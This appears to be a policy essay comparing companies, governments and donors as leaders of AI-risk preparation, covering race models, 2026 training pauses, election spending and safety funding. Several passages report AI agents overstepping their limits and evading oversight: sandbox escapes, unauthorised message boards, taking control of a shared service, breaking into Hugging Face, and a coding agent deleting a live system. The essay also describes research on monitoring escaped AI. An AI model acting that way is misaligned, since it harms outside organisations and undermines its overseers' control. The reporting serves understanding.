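In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, so the programme's expected benefit to society is $10 billion, ten times its cost.

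| Who decides | What they count | What the programme is worth to them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | The whole loss | $10 billion | Pay |
| A company that can lose at most $0.5 trillion | A twentieth of the loss | $0.5 billion | Decline |
| A country that bears a quarter of the loss | A quarter of the loss | $2.5 billion | Pay |
| An official there who counts only the third that falls in their term | A twelfth of the loss | About $0.8 billion | Decline |
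| A donor | Other people's losses, at a discount | Depends on the discount | Pay if another person's dollar is worth more than ten cents to them |

The company declines because it can't lose more than it is worth. Once a disaster has bankrupted it, any further damage costs its shareholders nothing. Competition makes the programme even less attractive. If the company's lead over its rivals is worth $50 billion and the programme brings a 10 per cent chance of losing it, the company's expected costs rise by $5 billion. It would then have to bear more than 60 per cent of the world's loss before the programme made financial sense for it.

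The donor's own share of the loss is tiny, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much they care about other people. Valuing other people's losses at ten cents on the dollar is a low threshold for someone with more money than they can spend, but nothing forces a donor to meet it.

The rule ignores the fact that the worst disasters would kill executives and their families along with everyone else, which a share price doesn't reflect. Nobody knows Δp, and someone who thinks the programme would lower the risk by one in 100,000 would put its value to society at $0.1 billion and refuse to pay without being selfish. Δp also depends on what others do, because one company's caution does little good if its competitors go ahead anyway.

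Governments can change these incentives. Making a company liable for the harm it causes raises s, at least up to the point of bankruptcy. Imposing the same requirement on every competitor lowers q. Belfield's plan to deny chips to companies that refuse oversight is even stronger, because a company that can't train its next model gains little from saving the cost of compliance.

### Companies in a race

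Even a company that expected to suffer from a disaster might take too few precautions if it had rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

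A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team with precaution level x considers cutting it by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth x · e, so the team expects to gain ε · x · e/µ.
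2. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team wins. With equal teams that happens one time in n, so the team expects to lose ε/n.
3. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives x = µ/(e · n). If that fraction is above 1, they take full precautions.

The probability of disaster is 1 − x. With µ set at 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) face a 50 per cent risk, and five face an 80 per cent risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but they show how strongly the number of rivals and the hostility between them can affect the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, as in Belfield's allied partnership.

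Information about capabilities unexpectedly increases the danger. If two bitter rivals know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when a rival is close behind.

That complicates plans that rely on openness. METR's report on how fast Anthropic was accelerating helped the public, but it also helped competitors judge how far behind they were. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by publishing more about a company's precautions than about its progress.

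*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hits every company equally. The companies therefore cut corners even though they would suffer the consequences themselves. A penalty that fell only on the company responsible would give it another reason to be careful.

Investors normally delay a risky and irreversible investment, and wait longer if a mistake would do more damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which holding back does not protect a player from a catastrophe that somebody else can cause. In this model, if the winner's advantage is large enough, the players race however large the catastrophe would be.

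Some papers dispute that racing is in the racers' interest. People who favour racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing makes dangerous mistakes more likely, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's decision to race encourages the other to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

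Much of this disagreement depends on what leaders believe. They have no reason to hurry if they expect a hurried AI to destroy its maker, but they do if they think the risk is small and the prize enormous. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out anything that might interrupt a race, such as a regulator or an enforceable agreement, so their model describes what happens if companies are left to themselves. That is the relevant case for judging whether companies should lead.

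Anthropic's policy has moved in the direction that such models suggest. In February 2026, the company dropped a pledge in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the rule, q is small for a company far ahead and large for one with a rival close behind.

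A company that cared only about the public could make the same choice, because a pause might barely lower the probability of a disaster if rivals carried on at full speed. The choice therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic put profit first, but its promise no longer covers a close race, which is when people would most want a company to keep it.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work later that year, at a cost to themselves. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached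 the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October.

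Some of that work helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* describes how the agents' tests led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them, so work that OpenAI paid for benefits millions of other people.

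Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up time for safety, which refutes the crudest version of the prediction but fits a more careful one. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could sue or take their business elsewhere. When a company's own systems break into other people's, it bears more of the damage than usual, so s is higher. The value of q was also probably low. Belfield notes that a frontier model takes months to train and occupies a large part of a company's computing power, so an 11-day halt is expensive but probably not enough to lose a race.

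Most of the pausing also came after something had gone wrong. The evidence about Astra is the exception, because OpenAI responded to a danger it expected from the model. This is the best sign in these episodes that a company can prepare before harm occurs when the decision is its own. A six-month pause while competitors carried on would be a harder test.

### What voters reward

A government ought to have a stronger motive to prepare than a company, because its country bears more of the loss. But officials make the decisions, and voters may not reward them for preventing harm. Healy and Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using American data on floods, storms, earthquakes and fires.

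The study covered five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in almost every US county. For each county, it compared the vote for the president's party with the damage from recent disasters and with federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. It compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national changes between elections, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result.

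Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

They estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness nevertheless prevented about $7.37 of damage within a four-year election cycle. Counting later years, and allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like flood barriers, they put the total at about $15. That is a better return than in the invented example. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. An extra dollar per person for preparedness before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and, by their estimate, left the country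 about $4 billion better off.

In the example, officials decline to prepare because the benefits arrive after they have left office. Healy and Malhotra found little support for that explanation. Voters ignored preparedness projects, even those that started and finished within one presidential term, and larger projects earned no more votes than small ones. The timing of relief spending didn't matter much either, since spending over three years had about the same effect as spending in the year before the election.

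Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness payments of that kind. Most preparation for advanced AI, such as testing models or detecting new pathogens, would also go towards shared needs and not direct payments.

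The $15 figure is for the average project, and the next one might be worth less if governments had already chosen the most urgent. The study is also observational, so something else in a county could have changed along with the spending. Healy and Malhotra looked at Senate elections too, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether members of Congress face the same incentives as presidents.

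They also describe cases in which voters did care about prevention. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government spent heavily on airport security, which passengers can see. Concern faded sooner after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of the city's residents named repairing its flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of its voters called hurricane and flood protection their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

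Governments may be able to make preparation more popular. In the late 1990s a US federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders in deciding how to do it. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points better in counties with the programme than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme reportedly helped to limit the damage.

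Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports later research finding that people oppose this spending because they lack information or hold misconceptions, not because they lack experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators underestimate how much the public wants preparedness. These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people may approve of a policy without changing their vote over it. Still, they suggest that a politician who explained the benefits might get more credit than Healy and Malhotra's results imply.

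AI has become much more visible to voters than flood control. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Politicians therefore have a reason to act on AI, but they face more pressure over things people can see, such as a data centre at the edge of town, than over a missing stockpile of protective equipment.

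### Election money and the charge of capture

Companies can also change what officials gain from acting. A common objection to government leadership is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. A company that could lose billions of dollars from a rule has a strong reason to fight it, while each person the rule would protect has little reason to organise.

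In 2026 two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors including Marc Andreessen. Public First started months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

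Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Elon Musk, who runs the frontier developer xAI, spent far more on the election, over $445 million. Sledge traces the AI groups' method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built up a large fund in 2024 and used it to oppose candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who didn't.

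The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June, but his defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

The industry's spending achieved less in November. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone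 to contested general-election races.

Winning candidates didn't always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's money.

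That is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to lead, but it may underestimate what the money can do. A federal law has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these stages, so an industry can lose many elections and still have enough allies to block or weaken it. Without a law, federal oversight depends on voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord of September 2026.

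Critics could make a similar charge against Public First. Large developers may be able to afford to comply with safety rules that would burden a smaller competitor, so a company can favour regulation for selfish reasons as well as good ones. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Voters who would like less AI had no comparable fund supporting them.

### Donors with fortunes in AI

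The same elections show that what philanthropy pays for depends on the philanthropist. Brockman and Amodei both help to run leading AI companies, but Brockman paid to resist regulation and Amodei paid to promote it. Each may believe he was helping the public. Being rich does not make a person more likely to pay for preparation, so donors can lead only if enough rich people happen to choose to spend their money on it.

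Donors who own AI shares have a financial reason to oppose rules that would lower the value of those shares. If a rule slowed development and cut share values by 5 per cent, supporting it would cost a donor with $10 billion in AI shares $500 million, on top of any grant. Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict, because the donor would then have $500 million less to give to other causes.

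Coefficient Giving has so far depended mainly on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook. The next wave of donations would come from holdings worth roughly $370 billion, largely shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for scrutinising AI would then rise and fall with the value of the companies being scrutinised. If their shares fell, there would be less money for auditing just as the case for it grew stronger.

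How much that matters depends on why the shares fell. If they fell because AI had stopped improving, a smaller budget might do little harm. But if a serious accident had frightened investors, investigators would lose funding when people needed them most. Donors could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and putting the proceeds into an endowment, though that is difficult before the companies list on a stock exchange.

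Grantees may also hesitate to criticise a company if their salaries depend on its success. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Redwood's large grant came from Coefficient rather than from OpenAI, so the investigation did not raise this problem in its most direct form. If OpenAI shares had funded that grant, a harsh report could have reduced the value of the fund that would pay for Redwood's next grant.

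Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* for keeping such work independent of the industry. They studied how outsiders might detect AI systems that had slipped out of human control, using evidence such as conversations that users publish and unexpected connections between computers. They argue that monitors also need to watch how systems behave once organisations use them, because most safety testing happens in controlled conditions before release. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

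Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring network, independent of AI developers, and consider sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step towards it. They base that conclusion on existing research and interviews with 14 experts, which can explain why monitors want independent funding but can't measure how much difference it makes. They think philanthropists could pay for the network now. It is less obvious which philanthropists count as outside the industry. Someone with a Facebook fortune probably does, but an Anthropic founder who pays with Anthropic shares arguably doesn't, even if he gives the monitors complete freedom.

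Berger's main reply is still that donors can act before governments do. He also told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although he acknowledged that its interests overlap substantially with the OpenAI Foundation's. The second reply is a reasonable defence of Coefficient as it is, because most of its money comes from elsewhere, but a weaker defence of the donations he expects next.

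For monitors, money from an AI fortune is still better than none, and usually better than a contract with the company itself. A company can decline to rehire a tester whose findings it dislikes, while a donor who has made a multi-year grant has less opportunity to punish one unfavorable report. Monitors would be even safer if they had several donors whose fortunes came from different industries, or if a government paid part of their costs.

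## Money: what each can spend and how quickly

Announcements about AI funding mix money that has been pledged, granted and paid. A donor may pledge $1 billion without saying when they will pay it. Approving a grant commits part of that money to a particular organisation, but the organisation can't use it to hire anyone until the donor pays. Many of the largest sums also cover things other than preparation, such as medical research or the cost of building AI itself.

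### What donors give now

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By September 2026 it was on track to give away $2 billion that year, Smith reported. Those totals include funding for malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare. Grants for technical AI safety research came to $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024.

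The $157 million excludes some spending on preparation. Coefficient also funds work on AI governance, and its biosecurity team works on protective equipment, safer buildings, pathogen detection and rapid medical countermeasures, which would help in a pandemic whether or not AI caused it.

Berger wrote in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. By May, Coefficient expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If it does, AI will account for about half of the $2 billion.

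The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer but has much less experience giving money away. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity's assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

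The OpenAI Foundation gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley (Observer, 2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026), so hardly any of the 2025 money can have gone to AI safety.

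The OpenAI Foundation's promises are much larger. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* notes that the foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025, with no time frame, for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its name for helping society withstand the risks of AI. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year, part of which it counts as early spending from the $25 billion.

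By early December, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If approvals count towards its target, the foundation met it early. But the money also funds medical research, jobs and community programmes, not just AI resilience.

A few months after the resilience programme began, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs it, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford it, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The sum is close to what Coefficient gave for technical AI safety in 2025, although the foundation's category is broader.

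The $1 billion is only 0.6 per cent of the foundation's assets. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year, which for this foundation would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply because the foundation qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The foundation also can't easily raise cash to spend faster, because almost all its wealth is a stake in a company that has not yet listed on a stock exchange.

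### The fortunes that may follow

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that sales of shares, mainly in Anthropic and OpenAI, would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. She modelled donors spending 10 per cent of that a year, or about $37 billion. Berger told Smith that this would equal what four or five Gates Foundations spend in a year, but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

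Of the two companies, only Anthropic has listed so far. It sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). The price rose to $111.50 when trading opened. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public, but observers don't expect it to list before 2027.

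Anthropic's listing hasn't yet produced much money for charity. The co-founders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares on sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. At $83 a share, that comes to just under $2 billion. Nearly all the rest of the $81.3 billion went to Anthropic itself. The listing makes it easier for future donors to value their shares and eventually sell them, but they still have to sell and then decide what to support.

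The 10 per cent payout is the assumption most open to doubt. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months, an annual rate of about 0.9 per cent of its assets. If all the new donors gave at that rate, $370 billion would produce about $3.3 billion a year instead of $37 billion. The foundation was just starting up, so its rate will probably rise, but it would have to rise more than tenfold to reach 10 per cent. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the money would go to preparing for AI, since a donor who made a fortune from AI might spend it on fighting malaria instead.

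### What governments and companies spend

The public bodies that specialise in advanced AI have small budgets by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025. Congress provided $10 million in 2024 for its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Commission started its AI Office that year with about €46.5 million. These figures are older than those for donors, and the budgets may have changed. The three budgets total roughly $150 million, about as much as Coefficient alone gave for technical AI safety in 2025.

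Governments also pay for cyber agencies, disease surveillance and armed forces, which would all help in an AI crisis but don't appear in an AI budget. Healy and Malhotra's figures for disaster relief show that governments could spend far more if they chose to, but they spent the relief money after the damage had happened.

Governments sometimes act quickly too. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. This is an exception to Berger's claim that donors move faster than governments, though one quick decision doesn't show that a government can keep acting this quickly.

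Companies' spending is harder to determine. After the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep investing in safety research and take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He didn't say how much the company would spend. OpenAI has published how fast its safety work grew in 2026, but a growth rate doesn't show the total.

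Even a small share of company revenue would be a lot of money for this field. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. One per cent of that would be $332 million, more than twice what Coefficient granted for technical AI safety in all of 2025. But revenue isn't spare cash, and an analyst quoted by The National warned of the enormous cost of developing and running the company's models.

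In September 2026 OpenAI, the company, committed $1 billion to one kind of preparation, cyberdefence, separately from the foundation's grants. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, along with training and technical support. Water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks are among the first due to receive this help.

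Discounted software could greatly help a small utility that can't afford the full price. But a $1 million discount usually costs the seller much less than $1 million, and it may bring the seller later business. The utility also can't use the discount to hire an independent tester or buy protective equipment. A donor's $1 billion in cash would be more flexible.

Companies can act fastest because they already have the staff and computers. During its 11-day halt in training, OpenAI could use its own agents to find security flaws without waiting for a legislature or grantmaker to approve funding.

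| Source of money | Amount | Stage | Share for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Over $1 billion | Directed to grants | $157 million for technical AI safety, plus governance and biosecurity |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | About $2 billion | Expected | About half for AI, if its May forecast was right |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion | Pledged without a date | AI resilience, after an unstated share for curing diseases |
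| OpenAI Foundation, eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | Approved; several hundred million dollars paid | Over $130 million in early AI resilience grants |
| New AI fortunes | $370 billion | Estimated assets | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Budget, 2025 | All |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | $10 million | Budget, 2024 | Most |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million | Starting funds, 2024 | Part; the office also promotes the use of AI |
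| OpenAI, the company | $1 billion | Promised as subsidised services | All, for cyberdefence |
| Anthropic | No sum given | Promised | Safety research |

Adding the rows wouldn't give a valid total, because only some of the sums are annual and Ransohoff's estimate may already include the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

### From a donor to a result

Coefficient's best example of a small grant to a project that grew is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient gave it $250,000. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

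MATS now trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, including at large AI companies and government institutes. Coefficient Giving's letter presents this as evidence that early bets compound. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, however, and some of them would probably have entered the field without it, so the 80 per cent overstates what the programme caused. (Berger also discloses that his wife works there.)

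The growth took several years. A similar grant made today might not produce its first large group of researchers until after the most important decisions about advanced AI have been made.

Money now tends to stall before it reaches an organisation. A grantmaker has to find a project, or notice a problem nobody is working on and look for someone to start a project on it, then assess the plan and the people before approving a grant. In 2026 Coefficient expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

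Coefficient extended the application deadline that spring because too few people had applied. Some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. It had also closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating organisations. The OpenAI Foundation also needed more people in August, when it described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations.

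If the new donors gave $37 billion a year and a tenth of it went to AI preparation, that would be $3.7 billion a year. Distributing it would take about 37 to 123 grantmakers, each handling $30 million to $100 million.

Some people in the field doubt that a shortage of staff is the real obstacle to spending faster. They point to established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and to a smaller fund that brings in temporary evaluators and gives away millions after a month or two of work. If that fund chooses its grants well, Coefficient could copy its approach.

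Coefficient replies that the fund mostly answers applications, while much of Coefficient's own work is spotting a gap and recruiting a founder, which takes far longer. It adds that some groups with unfilled budgets want money from other donors or are waiting for Coefficient to review them again. The reply explains why new organisations are slow to appear, but it is less convincing for the groups awaiting review, because temporary staff could presumably review them.

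### One large grantmaker or several

AI safety depends heavily on one source of money. Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder in the field. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all causes. Just over $200 million of that came from other donors, and the rest came from Good Ventures, one couple's foundation.

An organisation in that position may have no other funder to turn to if a single grantmaker rejects it. Its managers may start choosing projects by guessing what Coefficient would like. A dominant funder's mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient once gave a grant to OpenAI, which some people in AI safety now regard as a serious mistake. A dominant funder can also disappear, as the FTX Foundation did when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022.

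The time it takes one grantmaker to grow is another reason to want more of them. Even if Coefficient doubled its giving every year from $2 billion in 2026, it wouldn't reach $37 billion until 2031. Coefficient has told outside donors that it can usually recommend AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. By that estimate, another donor can do things that more money from Good Ventures can't.

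The case for a single large grantmaker is that it has experience and can compare every proposal with the rest. New funders would probably make worse choices at first, poach its staff and sometimes pay for the same project twice. Having several funders could also lead to the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project goes ahead because the most optimistic funder approves it, even if all the others refuse.

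Suppose, as an invented example, that each funder independently has a 50 per cent chance of backing a particular good project and a 5 per cent chance of backing a particular harmful one.

| Rule | Chance that the good project gets money | Chance that the harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 50% | 5% |
| Any one of five funders can pay | 97% | 23% |
| Two of the five must agree | 81% | 2% |

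A good project is much more likely to get funded when there are five possible funders instead of one, but so is a harmful project. If two of the five must agree, the good project is still more likely to get funded than it would be with one funder, and the harmful one is less likely. Funders could require two to agree only on projects that might be dangerous, such as research that could help someone design a pathogen, and let any one of them pay for something like a training course.

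These results depend on the funders judging independently. If five grantmakers hire from the same small community and read the same assessments, they will tend to miss the same good projects and approve the same bad ones, so a second grantmaker's approval will add little. Donors who want an independent second opinion would have to recruit from other fields, such as public health or engineering, even though those recruits would need time to learn about AI.

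## Expertise and access to the systems

Money can pay for experts, but a leader of preparation also has to know enough to point them at the right problems. That takes three kinds of knowledge:

- **How the models work:** what a model can do, why it behaves as it does, and which safeguards hold.
- **What is happening inside the companies:** which models exist, what staff use them for, and what has gone wrong.
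- **How society responds to emergencies:** who has to warn whom, which services are likely to fail first, and who can repair them.

| Candidate | How the models work | What is happening inside the companies | How society responds to emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Strong, because they train the models and can inspect and change them | Best placed, if staff notice problems and pass them on | Weak outside their own networks |
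| Governments | Good in specialist institutes | Weak until a company volunteers information or an investigator demands it | Strong in principle, through police, cyber agencies and health services |
| Donors | Good, through the researchers they fund | Weak, because those researchers need an invitation | Patchy, and strongest on pandemics |

Companies' knowledge of their own models has limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI knew more than anyone else about the models behind the agents, but it was still late to find out what the agents had done.

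### Testing a model from outside

A developer that lets outsiders test a closed model chooses which version they test, how heavily they can use it and whether its safeguards stay on. Many models run behind classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A tester who can't switch these off learns how well they work, but not what the model could do without them.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, imitation computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. OpenAI (2026), in its first account of the Hugging Face attack, cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex, many-step attacks. OpenAI concluded from the attack that these abilities carry over to the real world. A government team had therefore measured an ability that mattered in a real attack, and had done so well enough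 for OpenAI to rely on the result.

But the institute's test could not have shown what agents were doing inside OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The pre-release review that the US government has set up would not normally cover a model that isn't meant for release.

Government testers can compare models from several companies, which gives them an advantage over any single developer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, note that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. They cite an incident report from the institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. One company might take such behaviour for an oddity of its own model, but a tester who had seen it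 in two companies' models would have reason to warn everyone.

### Who knew what, and when

The attack originated in OpenAI's safety testing. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

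| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other messages in a shared software service, and some reach the internet | A team at OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym test | The responders, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The service fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it; they make repairs and cyber tests resume | The responders, but senior staff don't realise that the messages matter |
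| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which doesn't know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI still doesn't know that its agents are responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | Both companies |
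| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack | The public |

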